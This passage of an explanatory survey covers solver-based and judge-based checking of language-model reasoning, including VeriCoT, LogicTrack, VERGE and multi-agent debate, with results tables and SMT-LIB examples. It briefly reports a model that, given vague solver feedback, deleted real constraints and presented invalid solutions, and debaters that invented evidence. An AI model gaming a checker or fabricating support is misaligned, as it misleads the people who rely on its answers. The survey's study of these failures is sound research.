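A revised chain can also pass without resolving the original problem. In the new version of the connexin argument, the model wrote that one kind of hemichannel, Cx43, admits both small and large molecules. Under the formulas, every hemichannel still admits only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, and large molecules still weigh more than that. The formulas are consistent only because they don't require any large molecule to exist.

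Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT to choose training data for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on either a random sample of Claude's chains or chains that had passed both the solver and the judge. They then added preference training on pairs of chains for the same question, one that had passed and one that had failed.

| Training | BioASQ pass rate | BioASQ accuracy | ProofWriter pass rate | ProofWriter accuracy |
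|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 77.4% | 21.8% | 47.5% |
| Random chains | 22.9% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 47.3% |
| Passed chains | 22.9% | 79.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Passed chains, then preference pairs | 26.8% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 51.8% |

Training on chains that passed the solver check gave accuracy 1.2 points higher on BioASQ and 3.8 points higher on ProofWriter than training on random chains. Each test set has only a few hundred questions, so differences of this size are uncertain. Chains that pass are more likely to have correct answers, which may explain the gain, and selecting them does not require an answer key. Preference training then raised the pass rate by about 4 points on each test set but barely changed accuracy.

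The conference version adds reinforcement learning runs of only four steps, according to its results table. Rewarding both a correct answer and a VeriCoT pass gave 59.5% accuracy on ProofWriter, compared with 58.5% for rewarding correct answers alone. On BioASQ, the figures were 77.6% and 76.2%.

### Testing checkers against labelled steps

Feng and colleagues use "precision" to mean the share of passed chains with correct answers, so a passed chain with an invalid step counts as a success if its answer happens to be right.

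For a step checker, precision should mean the share of accepted steps that are valid. Measuring it requires labelling each step as valid or invalid. The VeriCoT experiments lack these labels, so they cannot show how often VeriCoT accepts an invalid step or rejects a valid one.

*Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2025) presents a test set with such labels, containing 1,409 chains and 5,194 steps. Some chains began as correct proofs, which the researchers damaged, for example by negating a statement or removing a premise. Others came from Mixtral and Llama models, and the researchers labelled these by hand, with 98.6% agreement between annotators.

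They tested LINC, the combination of a translating model and a theorem prover described earlier, as a step checker. LINC's prover is not an SMT solver, but LINC has the same translation problem. They also asked a model directly whether each step's premises entail its conclusion. Both methods used Llama 3 8B, so the comparison isolates the effect of translating into logic and using a prover.

A third method, the researchers' own VANESSA, uses hand-written grammar patterns to find words such as "and" and "if", and leaves the simple statements between them in English. A language model then judges whether one simple statement implies another, and a logic program does the rest of the checking. In a stricter mode, VANESSA replaces the language model with exact text matching.

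The table gives results for FOLIO, a dataset of expert-written logic problems. The ranges cover reasoning chains from three models, and the last column is calculated from the published scores and the share of valid steps.

| Method | Accepted steps that were valid | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every step if the final answer is correct | 53–72% | 55–69% | 41–54% |
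| Llama 3 asked directly | 60–74% | 88–95% | 63–68% |
| LINC with Llama 3 | 83–87% | 48–55% | 9–17% |
| VANESSA with Llama 3 | 74–81% | 60–69% | 24–30% |
| VANESSA with exact matching | 94–97% | 16–26% | 1–2% |

The first row matters for VeriCoT because it shows that a correct answer is poor evidence of valid steps. Between 51% and 67% of all steps were valid, so accepting steps when the final answer was correct was only slightly better than accepting them at random.

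When asked directly, Llama 3 approved about two-thirds of the invalid steps. LINC, which uses a prover, approved only 9–17% of them, but it also rejected about half of the valid steps. Many of these rejections were due to translation problems, because LINC produced an error on 24–30% of the FOLIO steps and the researchers counted every error as a rejection. On EntailmentBank, which has more varied wording, LINC produced errors on about 45% of steps and accepted only about a quarter of the valid ones. It accepted more than 80% of the valid steps in the artificial ProofWriter puzzles.

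Llama 3 8B is far weaker than current models, which should make fewer mistakes in both translating and judging. The exact rates are therefore out of date, and a stronger model could narrow the gap between the two methods.

On FOLIO, the share of accepted steps that were valid fell from 74–81% to 56–69% when the researchers replaced VANESSA's logic program with a conventional solver. They attribute the drop to classical logic, in which contradictory premises entail everything and any true statement B entails "if A then B", even when A is irrelevant. VANESSA's rules block both kinds of inference.

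Other errors came from the language model. VANESSA accepted the argument that all professional tennis players are athletes and Djokovic is an athlete, so Djokovic is a professional tennis player. The model had treated being an athlete as implying being a tennis player, probably because its training data included facts about Djokovic.

### Checkers that use Z3

Two labelled studies used Z3 itself. Chen, Cao and Pan (2025), in *LLMSR@XLLM25*, tested a system called SWRV, short for Step-Wise Reasoning and Verification, on logic puzzles that Llama 3 8B had tried to solve. SWRV splits each chain into statements, pairs each statement with the evidence given for it, and checks whether the statement follows from that evidence. The researchers compared three ways of doing the last part, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall:

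- Llama 3 8B, asked directly, scored 0.067.
- Z3, with formulas written by OpenAI's o3-mini-high, scored 0.078.
- o3-mini-high, asked directly, scored 0.124.

Chen, Cao and Pan conclude that Z3 improves verification, but their comparison favors Z3 because a much stronger model wrote its formulas. The stronger model did better when it judged the steps itself. The Z3 pipeline worked only about 72% of the time, and SWRV treats a step as correct when its verifier reaches no conclusion. All three scores are low partly because a step counts only if SWRV extracted the statement and its evidence correctly, and it often did not.

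One printed example shows that a verdict can be right even when the translation is wrong. A puzzle assigns recruits to branches of an army and states that F is an engineer. The model wrote that F must be an engineer because F and G cannot be in the same branch. That reason does not support the statement, so the verdict of "false" was correct. But the translator had left the reason out and given Z3 no evidence, so the step would have failed even with a good reason.

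*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a system that uses a stronger model, GPT-5. ReasonDiag searches the web to check factual claims and uses Z3 to check whether each step follows from its premises. The researchers had annotators label the 1,171 sentences that made a checkable claim in 13 long reasoning chains. Here precision is the share of flagged sentences that contain errors, and recall is the share of errors that the system flags.

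| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5 with a sentence-by-sentence prompt | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5 with a prompt adapted from section-level grading | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |

ReasonDiag found more errors than GPT-5 did with its better prompt, but it also raised more false alarms. Some of these false alarms occur because ReasonDiag is designed to flag a factual claim whenever the sources conflict or the search finds no sources. It also treats small logical leaps and unstated assumptions as errors, whereas VeriCoT would try to supply the missing premise. The study does not score Z3 separately, so it is unclear how many of the correct flags or false alarms came from the solver.

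The researchers chose high recall because ReasonDiag shows its flags to a person who can dismiss the mistaken ones. They argue that a reader spends less time checking a short list of suspect steps than searching a long chain for an error the system missed.

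## Experiments in which the verdict makes the model revise

A step checker can return its verdict to the model so that the model can correct its reasoning. In the VeriCoT experiments, revision raised verification pass rates much more than accuracy. Two systems from 2026 make revision part of the method. LogicTrack checks each step before the model writes the next, while VERGE checks a complete answer and has the model rewrite it.

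### How LogicTrack checks a step

In the system that Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LogicTrack*, the model writes each step in three parts. The premises come from the question or from earlier steps, the explanation supplies background knowledge such as "a father is a parent", and the last part states the new fact. LogicTrack then does the following:

1. GPT-4o-mini translates the three parts into SMT-LIB, and tries again if the solver cannot read the result.
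2. Z3 tests whether the premises and explanation entail the new fact.
3. GPT-4o-mini, now acting as an LLM judge, checks that the premises come from the question and that the background knowledge is acceptable. LogicTrack also checks that these statements are consistent with one another.
4. LogicTrack combines the results into a score and either keeps the step or has the model rewrite it.

The score is a weighted sum:

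score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verdict

Fidelity is 1 if the premises and explanation pass every check in item 3, and 0 otherwise. The verdict is 1 if the new fact follows, 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation keeps failing, and a constant α between 0 and 1 if the step remains undecided. LogicTrack keeps a step if it scores at least 0.8 and the chain's average score so far is at least 0.5.

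Hu and colleagues do not state the values of λ and α, which determine how strict the test is. If λ is 0.5, a step that follows from invented premises scores 0.5 and fails, as does a well-grounded step that the solver refutes. At that λ, a well-grounded step that the solver leaves undecided passes if α is at least 0.6. If λ is 0.8 or more, a well-grounded step passes whatever the solver finds.

When a step fails, LogicTrack gives the model a short description of the problem, and the model tries again from that point. After two failed rewrites, LogicTrack keeps the highest-scoring attempt and moves on. A finished chain can therefore contain steps that failed the check, and later steps can use the conclusions of those failed steps as premises.

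### Results for LogicTrack

Hu and colleagues compared LogicTrack with ordinary chain of thought, using seven models and eight test sets. The test sets include FOLIO, ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and the SARA tax questions, along with tests of reading comprehension, everyday inference, school science and syllogisms. For each model and test set, they measured accuracy, the share of steps that fail the check, and accuracy weighted by the share of steps that pass. LogicTrack did better in 133 of the 168 comparisons.

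Most of these improvements are in the two measures that depend on LogicTrack's own checks, where it did better in 104 of 112 comparisons. Accuracy rose in only 29 of 56 comparisons, fell in 18 and stayed the same in 9. LogicTrack has the model rewrite failed steps and keeps the best-scoring attempt, so more steps would pass even if the reasoning got no better.

| Model | Accuracy, chain of thought | Accuracy, LogicTrack | Correct and every step passed, chain of thought | Correct and every step passed, LogicTrack |
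|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% | 81.1% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 78.5% | 21.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% | 70.4% | 26.1% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 56.8% | 9.2% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6% | 52.8% | 18.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3% | 70.6% | 16.3% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0% | 75.1% | 23.8% | 41.4% |

GPT-4o-mini, which also did the translating and judging for every other model, gained the most. Its accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 54.3% to 79.9%. On LogiQA, a reading comprehension test, its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 54.6%, even though the share of steps that failed the check dropped from 46% to 16%.

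To find out which part of the score helped, Hu and colleagues ran LogicTrack on SARA with each part alone:

| Score used | GPT-4o-mini accuracy | GPT-4o-mini failed steps | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B failed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chain of thought) | 60.3% | 32.6% | 52.9% | 39.1% |
| Fidelity only | 71.0% | 37.2% | 64.0% | 48.8% |
| Solver verdict only | 73.2% | 15.8% | 62.5% | 7.9% |
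| Both | 73.2% | 10.8% | 63.6% | 9.9% |

Either part alone produced nearly all of the accuracy gain. The solver's verdict mainly affected the share of steps that passed. Some of the accuracy gain may come from giving the model more attempts, which can't be ruled out because the study has no comparison in which the model rewrites steps at random.

### Search methods, fine-tuning and cost

LogicTrack normally extends a single chain. Hu and colleagues also tried beam search, which develops several partial chains at once and continues those with the best average scores, and Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between high-scoring chains and less explored ones. On SARA, the single-chain method gave GPT-4o-mini the highest accuracy (73.2%, against 72.1% for tree search and 69.1% for beam search). With Llama the order was reversed, with beam search at 65.4%, tree search at 64.3% and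 the single-chain method at 63.6%. The single-chain method had the fewest failed steps with both models. The researchers attribute this to immediate feedback, because the model is told what was wrong with a step before it tries again.

Three of the models were then fine-tuned on LogicTrack's records. Many of the roughly 6,000 training examples contain a rejected step, followed by a special marker that means "go back" and a corrected step that passed. After training, the models can produce the marker and correct themselves without a solver. Their accuracy rose above what LogicTrack had achieved, to 68.1% for Llama, 63.1% for Mistral and 71.2% for Qwen2.5 7B.

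The fine-tuned models' steps did not pass more often than before, although Hu and colleagues write that the models have internalized the checking. Averaged over the eight test sets, the share of failed steps rose from 42% to 43% for Llama and from 38% to 46% for Mistral. It fell for Qwen, but only because the original model had written no steps on the science test. The models may have learned the style of the test questions instead, since seven of the eight test sets had related training examples. On SARA, which had none, accuracy rose by 10 points for Llama and 1 point for Qwen but fell by 8 points for Mistral. The records of rejected steps had some value, because Qwen had more failed steps when trained without them.

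The study gives no running times or token counts. Each attempt at a step needs extra model calls for translation and judging, and the model can rewrite a step up to twice. *interwhen* (2026) describes an arrangement that uses less compute, in which checkers, some built on Z3, run while the model is writing and interrupt it only when they find a violation.

### How VERGE checks an answer

VERGE, by Singh and colleagues, starts from a complete answer. A language model splits it into claims that can be true or false independently, then sorts them into six types. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to Z3. Commonsense, vague and probabilistic claims go to five LLM judges, all Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose votes are weighted by their stated confidence. The sorting was 94% accurate on 54 test claims, which included idioms such as "gave 110% effort", which contains a number but makes no mathematical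 claim.

The model translates each claim for Z3 three times, and VERGE uses the solver to check whether the translations agree. Suppose the claim is "Charlie is at most 18" and the model writes:

- F₁: `(<= age 18)`
- F₂: `(not (> age 18))`
- F₃: `(< age 18)`

Two formulas are equivalent if no case makes one true and the other false. To compare F₁ with F₂, the solver tests ¬(F₁ ↔ F₂), where ↔ means "has the same truth value as". The solver returns `unsat`, so they are equivalent despite their different wording. The same test for F₁ and F₃ returns `sat`, with an age of 18 as the case where they differ. VERGE accepts a formula if at least two of the three translations are equivalent, so it would accept F₁.

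In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) applied the same test to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, with five translations of each. The translations disagreed for 12 requirements, sometimes because the wording was ambiguous. For example, one rule covered flow rates of "0 to 200" millilitres per minute and another covered "200 to 400", and the translations differed on which rule applied at exactly 200.

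A model can make the same mistake twice, so agreement does not prove that a translation is faithful. VERGE also has the model translate the formula back into English and compares the result with the original. *FOL-Proof* (2026) notes that checks of faithfulness to the source sentence generally rely on LLM judgments, learned reconstructions or rules of thumb.

If the translations disagree, the model tries again. VERGE requires the revised formula to entail the old one. This stops the model from weakening a claim so that the solver accepts it, but it also blocks some corrections. For example, if the first formula was "at most 17" and the correct one is "at most 18", VERGE would reject the correction because "at most 18" does not entail "at most 17".

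### Minimal correction sets

When claims contradict one another, VERGE looks for a minimal correction set. This is a set of claims whose removal makes the remaining claims consistent, and from which no claim can be put back without restoring a conflict. Suppose the premises say that Charlie is 17 or 18, and an answer contains three claims:

- A: Charlie is 18.
- B: Charlie is 17.
- C: Charlie is under 18.

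Each claim is compatible with the premises. A conflicts with B and with C, but B and C are compatible with each other. Removing A restores consistency, so {A} is a minimal correction set. {B, C} is another, because removing both leaves only A, and putting either one back creates a conflict. {A, B} is not minimal, because removing A alone is enough.

VERGE finds a set by going through the claims from most to least confident. It keeps a claim if the solver finds it consistent with the premises and the claims kept so far, and otherwise puts it in the correction set. The order affects the result:

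| Order | Kept | Correction set |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | {B, C} |
| B, C, A | B, C | {A} |

This takes one solver call per claim, so an answer with 20 claims needs 20 calls, while testing every subset would take more than a million. The result is always minimal in the sense above, but another set may be smaller, as {A} is here. The solver cannot determine which claims are false. If Charlie is 17 but the model gives its highest confidence to the claim that he is 18, the feedback will list both true claims for removal.

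Singh and colleagues illustrate the feedback with a law school admission question about scheduling student reports. The model first chose an option that left only afternoon slots for Olivia, who can't report in the afternoon. VERGE reported the conflict and suggested changing the chosen option or another student's slot. The model then picked the correct option.

### How VERGE scores an answer

VERGE gives each claim 1 point if the premises entail it, 0.9 if the judges support it, 0.7 if it is consistent with the premises but not entailed, and 0 if it is contradicted or fails in some other way. If m is the mean of these scores and s is their standard deviation, the score for the whole answer is:

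score = m × max(0.5, 1 − s / (m + 0.01))

The second factor lowers the score by up to half when results are mixed. VERGE accepts the answer if it scores at least 0.75 and a joint check finds no conflict among its claims. Otherwise the model revises it, for up to three rounds in total.

For example, an answer with two proved claims and one contradicted claim has scores of 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is about 0.667 and their standard deviation about 0.471. Since 1 − 0.471/0.677 is about 0.30, the minimum factor of 0.5 applies. The final score is about 0.33, and the model has to revise.

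If an answer has three claims and the judges support all of them, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0, so the answer scores 0.9 and passes the threshold, although the solver has proved none of the claims. The joint check treats judged claims as true-or-false variables, so it can find a conflict only if the model has supplied formulas that link those claims to others. By contrast, an answer whose claims are all consistent but not entailed scores 0.7 and fails. This is a problem for exam questions that ask what *could* be true, where the right answer only has to be possible.

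A long answer can also pass even if the solver has refuted one of its claims. An answer with 22 proved claims and one contradicted claim scores about 0.755, and the joint check leaves out claims already found contradictory.

VERGE's software may not follow this formula exactly. In one printed example, claims with scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0 give a total of 0.466, which is roughly their mean, while the formula gives 0.23. The accuracy figures below don't depend directly on this score, because Singh and colleagues compared the final answers with an answer key.

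### VERGE's results

The table shows accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. "Other prompting" is whichever scored higher, a vote over three answers or three rounds of self-criticism. "Other solver methods" is the best of up to four systems, including LINC and Logic-LM. The last column shows a version of VERGE with no solver, in which LLM judges check every claim.

| Test set | Chain of thought | Other prompting | Other solver methods | VERGE | VERGE, judges only |
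|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 32.0% | 42.9% | 54.2% | 84.7% | 80.8% |
| ProofWriter | 52.4% | 67.2% | 98.4% | 89.9% | 75.8% |
| ZebraLogic (grid puzzles) | 84.0% | 77.8% | 28.2% | 91.0% | 70.2% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 87.8% | 88.7% | 32.2% | 91.7% | 84.6% |
| Big-Bench Extra Hard | 38.4% | 41.8% | 20.2% | 58.9% | 41.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.2% | 14.0% | 6.4% | 30.5% | 13.2% |

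VERGE did best on every test except ProofWriter, where a method called Proof of Thought beat it with all three models. Proof of Thought translates the whole problem into one program and lets the solver find the answer. That works well for artificial puzzles with rigid wording, where splitting and sorting claims only adds complexity.

Removing the solver lowered average accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and removing correction sets lowered it by 5.1 points. Sending every claim to the solver lowered it by 6.1 points and cut accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam from 30.5% to 15.2%. Many claims in that exam's questions are hard to express in logic.

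### Whether weak baselines inflate the gains

Much of the largest gain, on FOLIO, comes from a weak baseline. FOLIO questions have three possible answers, so the baseline score of 32.0% is about what guessing would achieve. In the LogicTrack study, GPT-4o-mini scored 69% on FOLIO with ordinary chain of thought, and even Qwen2.5 7B scored 59%. When Singh and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the baseline was 70.4% and VERGE reached 87.9%, a gain of 17.5 points instead of 52.7.

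Other baselines look reasonable. The 14.2% on Humanity's Last Exam is close to the 14.9% that the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports without tools. The 87.8% on AR-LSAT is higher than the 78% that *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) found for the same model on law school admission questions. On ZebraLogic, VERGE's 91.0% is about the same as the best leaderboard score in June 2026. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini reached 91.7% there with plain prompting.

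A single chain of thought also uses much less compute than VERGE, which runs up to three rounds with several translations or five judges for each claim. GPT-OSS also benefits from the judges, because they are a different model that does far better on FOLIO. The judges-only version is a fairer baseline, since it also revises and uses the same judges. VERGE scores higher than this version on all six tests, by 3.9 points on FOLIO and by up to 20.8 on ZebraLogic. The solver therefore seems to help, but on average it accounts for 13.4 of the 23 points VERGE gains over chain of thought.

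The results for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B suggest that much of VERGE's accuracy can come from the judges. Only about 30% of the formulas it wrote were valid, and VERGE sends a claim to the judges if its formula does not run. Yet VERGE scored 89.2% on FOLIO with this model, more than with the larger one.

For answers with more than 20 claims, each round takes 15 to 30 seconds, compared with a few seconds for chain of thought. Z3 takes less than 0.2 seconds per check on average, so most of the delay comes from the language models.

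### What the feedback should contain

Models revise better when the feedback is more specific. In VERGE, average accuracy was 63% when the model received only a notice that its answer had failed, 67% when it received the conflicting statements, and 74% when it received the full feedback, including correction sets.

Hall and Eiers tested this more directly with 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered, and Z3 checked whether the machine's safety rules entailed the answer. The researchers changed only the feedback after a rejection:

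| Feedback | Answers accepted in the end |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| "Rejected", with no details | 58.5% |
| The rules that the answer violated | 80.0% |
| The violated rules and a counterexample | 98.5% |

The counterexample shows exactly what the model got wrong. But the same solver supplied the counterexamples and determined which answers were correct, so if the formal rules don't match the written ones, the model will learn to satisfy the wrong rules.

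Vague feedback can also make answers worse. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, gave DeepSeek-V3.2 14 problems with no solution, such as coloring four regions that all border one another with only three colors. The model translated each problem into a logic program for a solver. When told only that the solver had found no solution, the model weakened or deleted a real constraint and then presented an invalid solution on 11 of the 14 problems. It did this on only one problem when the feedback listed a minimal set of conflicting constraints and allowed for the possibility that the problem had no solution. When the model answered directly, without a solver, it presented no invalid solutions.

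A stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, gained almost nothing from the more detailed feedback. On the full set of 77 problems, it answered 89.6% correctly with the solver and 98.7% with chain of thought. Nearly all of this gap came from scheduling problems that the model could not translate properly.

In some tasks, hints about what to work out next help the model more than checks on its steps. In *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku worked on grid puzzles one deduction at a time, while a simple constraint program rejected any deduction that contradicted earlier ones. The program could also give hints, such as "Blake's drink must be one of: Coffee, Juice". The model solved 72% of the puzzles with the checks alone and all of them with the hints alone. The hints helped more because the model's deductions were usually correct and its main difficulty was choosing the next one.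 However, the program also does part of the reasoning when it gives a hint, since in this example it has already ruled out the other drinks.

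## Experiments that combine solvers with debate among models

In LogicTrack and VERGE, a model revises its work after a checker rejects it, whereas in multi-agent debate the objections come from other models. Several model instances answer the same question, read one another's arguments and revise, and then a vote or a judge picks the final answer. Debate needs no translation into logic, so it also works on questions that a solver cannot handle, but it does not prove that the winning argument is valid.

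### Plain debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the protocol that later studies often start from. Three copies of ChatGPT answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the other two answers, with their reasoning, and writes an updated answer.

| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school math problems |
|---|---|---|
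| One model | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One model that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate clearly beat the vote on arithmetic. On the math problems its lead was 4 points, about the size of the error margins. Debate takes more computation because every copy reads the other answers and responds in each round. In some cases all the copies started with wrong answers and still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers cannot do.

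A later paper, *Debate or Vote* (2025), tested voting and debate separately on seven benchmarks and found that majority voting alone accounts for most of the gains. It also proves that in an idealized debate, where agents adjust their beliefs in response to their peers' answers, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning its expected value stays the same from one round to the next. If an agent starts out 60% confident in the correct answer, a particular debate may raise or lower that figure, but the average over many debates is still 60%. The theorem does not cover agents that can tell a good argument from a bad one.

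### Controlled studies of debate

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested debate among models on logic puzzles, without using a solver. Each puzzle has four to nine players. A knight always tells the truth, a knave always lies, and a spy may do either. The models have to work out each player's role from what the players say. Each model first assigns all the roles on its own. The models then discuss one player at a time, and each may change its answer for that player. At the end they vote on each role, and a separate model such as GPT-5 breaks ties.

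| Players | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Average model before | Average model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 27.1% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 22.7% | 44.9% |

These gains look much larger than those in other studies, but the vote was a weak baseline. Before the debate, the vote was right less often than the average model, probably because many teams mixed strong and weak models, and two weak models can outvote a strong one. The researchers conclude that a team's strongest member limits what the team can achieve. Debate may therefore have spread the strongest model's answers to the others without producing better ones.

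Giving each model a second turn did not significantly change accuracy, and neither did showing the models one another's confidence. Larger teams did better, but the researchers enlarged a team by adding the strongest model, so that model's ability, rather than the team's size, may explain the gain.

Models that started in a wrong majority usually did not end the round with the right role. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of such cases, GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, in 3.6%. When the majority was right at the start, each model in it stayed right more than 97% of the time.

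The instructions given to the debaters also matter. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests pairs of models that look for mistakes in GPT-4's responses. One model in each pair also acts as judge. In the competitive version, each debater tries to persuade the judge of its assigned side. In the consensus version, the debaters try to agree. In the collaborative version, they supply missing evidence and concede correct points, and the system checks that their quotations match the source exactly. The table shows average F2 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and give more weight to finding every mistake than to avoiding false alarms.

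| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |

Competitive debaters invented evidence and overstated their case. Debaters who sought consensus repeated each other and dropped objections that would have helped the judge. Collaboration beat both, but GPT-4o-mini still did slightly worse with the much weaker Mistral Small as a partner than it did alone.

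Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give an exact formula for how much debate gains over a vote on the initial answers:

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the initial vote is wrong, and R is the share of those that debate corrects. N is the share of questions on which no agent starts with the right answer, and I is the share of those that debate solves. V is the share of questions on which the initial vote is right, and L is the share of those that debate makes wrong.

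In one test, four variants of the small model Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions from several subjects. The initial vote was right on 72.3% of the questions, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%, so H, the difference between the two, was 11.7 percentage points. After five rounds and a final judgment, accuracy was 76.3%, a gain of 4 points. By then, at least one agent had the right answer on only 76.3% of the questions. Therefore, on at least 7.7% of the questions, every agent that started with the right answer gave it up during the discussion.

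Some of the gain comes from the exchange of arguments. Across four groups of agents and five benchmarks, the same final judgment gave 76.5% accuracy when applied to the initial answers and 78.5% after three rounds. The researchers also showed models pairs of arguments of equal length, one correct and one wrong, after deleting every mention of an answer. The correct arguments moved the models further towards the right answer, so these models responded to the reasoning as well as to the number of peers on each side.

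### Why agreement does not show validity

Whether a step follows from its premises does not depend on how many models accept it. Five models might all approve the opening chain about the number 7 because 7 is odd, but the chain would still be invalid.

Agreement can still be evidence that an answer is right, but how strong it is depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of m agents is right with the same probability. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' results. The share of agents that are right then has this variance:

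σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows. A large group whose members are usually right will then almost always have a correct majority. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ² with five agents and still about 0.5σ² with 500.

*TRACE* (2026) concludes that a debate among copies of one model is nearly equivalent to using a single agent, and that each extra agent helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the others'. For debates between language models, this is a modelling assumption, because the underlying theorem covers a simpler setting. In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Estornell and Liu prove that agents with similar abilities or similar answers can converge on the majority opinion even when the majority shares a misconception, which survives because no agent objects to it.

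### A dispute over the word "or"

A solver can help when agents disagree because they have read a sentence differently. Suppose a menu states that orders with soup or salad, and no others, get the meal price. A customer orders both. Agent A thinks that "or" allows both, so the order gets the meal price. Agent B thinks that it means exactly one, so the order does not. Each agent translates the rule in its own way, and the solver tests each conclusion:

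```
(declare-const soup Bool)
(declare-const salad Bool)
(declare-const meal Bool)            ; the order gets the meal price
(assert soup)
(assert salad)

(push 1)                             ; agent A
(assert (= meal (or soup salad)))
(assert (not meal))                  ; "gets the meal price", negated
(check-sat)                          ; unsat
(pop 1)

(push 1)                             ; agent B
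(assert (= meal (xor soup salad)))   ; xor means exactly one
(assert (not (not meal)))            ; "does not get it", negated
(check-sat)                          ; unsat
(pop 1)
```

Both derivations pass, although their conclusions contradict each other. Each conclusion follows from its own version of the rule. To find out where the versions differ, the solver can run the equivalence test that VERGE applies to its translations:

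```
(declare-const soup Bool)
(declare-const salad Bool)
(assert (not (= (or soup salad) (xor soup salad))))
(check-sat)                          ; sat: soup and salad are both true
```

The two versions differ only for an order that includes both items, which is what this customer wants. The agents' whole dispute therefore depends on whether "or" allows both. The solver cannot determine what the menu's author meant, because each formula already contains one agent's interpretation.

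In further discussion, agent B might find another line on the menu saying that orders with both soup and salad are charged full price. As a formula, this is `(=> (and soup salad) (not meal))`. For this order, the solver would report that the formula contradicts agent A's version of the rule and is consistent with agent B's. If the menu has no such line, someone at the restaurant has to decide, because a vote among the models would only show which reading most of them chose.

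Debate can therefore help agents choose formulas, for example when one agent notices a second reading or a premise that another left out. The solver determines what follows from the formulas and whether two translations differ. If both agents had misread the rule in the same way, their formulas would be equivalent, both derivations would pass, and neither agent would have a reason to look for the other line.

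Four systems from 2026 combine several agents or classifiers with a formal checker. Of these, only MAD-Logic has language models debate with the help of an SMT solver. FregeLogic takes a vote without discussion, MAC-Reasoner divides one task among cooperating agents, and CoEvo holds debates but settles them with a different kind of checker.

### Solvers among the debaters

*Enhancing Complex Symbolic Logical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, an ICLR 2026 paper, introduces a debate between agents that reason in formal languages and agents that reason in ordinary language. A PaperNotes summary, *MAD-Logic* (2026), describes the protocol:

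1. Three agents translate the whole problem, one into logic programming rules, one into first-order logic and one into a satisfiability problem. They read one another's translations and correct their own.
2. A separate solver works on each translation. Pyke handles the rules, Prover9 the first-order logic and Z3 the satisfiability problem. Two other methods, one of them chain of thought, solve the problem in ordinary language.
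3. A language model turns each solver's derivation into prose. Over several rounds, it rewrites each argument after reading the others.
4. A majority vote picks the answer.

*Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) found that the best symbolic language varies from problem to problem, which supports using three. Cheng (2026), in *Empowering LLMs with Symbolic Representation and Reasoning*, explains why it helps to include both solvers and language models as agents: solvers produce verifiable reasoning but are sensitive to translation errors, while language models tolerate an imperfect translation but may invent facts.

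To reduce token use, an agent receives another's argument only if a score for that exchange is at least as high as the average score so far. The score rises with the sender's confidence relative to the receiver's and with the difference between their arguments. This method used 25% fewer tokens than letting every agent read every argument, and accuracy was slightly higher. However, the method relies on the models' own estimates of their confidence.

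The researchers tested four models on six benchmarks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on three of them. CortexDebate is an earlier method for debates in ordinary language.

| Method | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | Logical Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 81.2% | 67.2% | 69.7% |
| CortexDebate | 99.6% | 90.8% | 92.3% |
| MAD-Logic | 100.0% | 92.0% | 94.3% |
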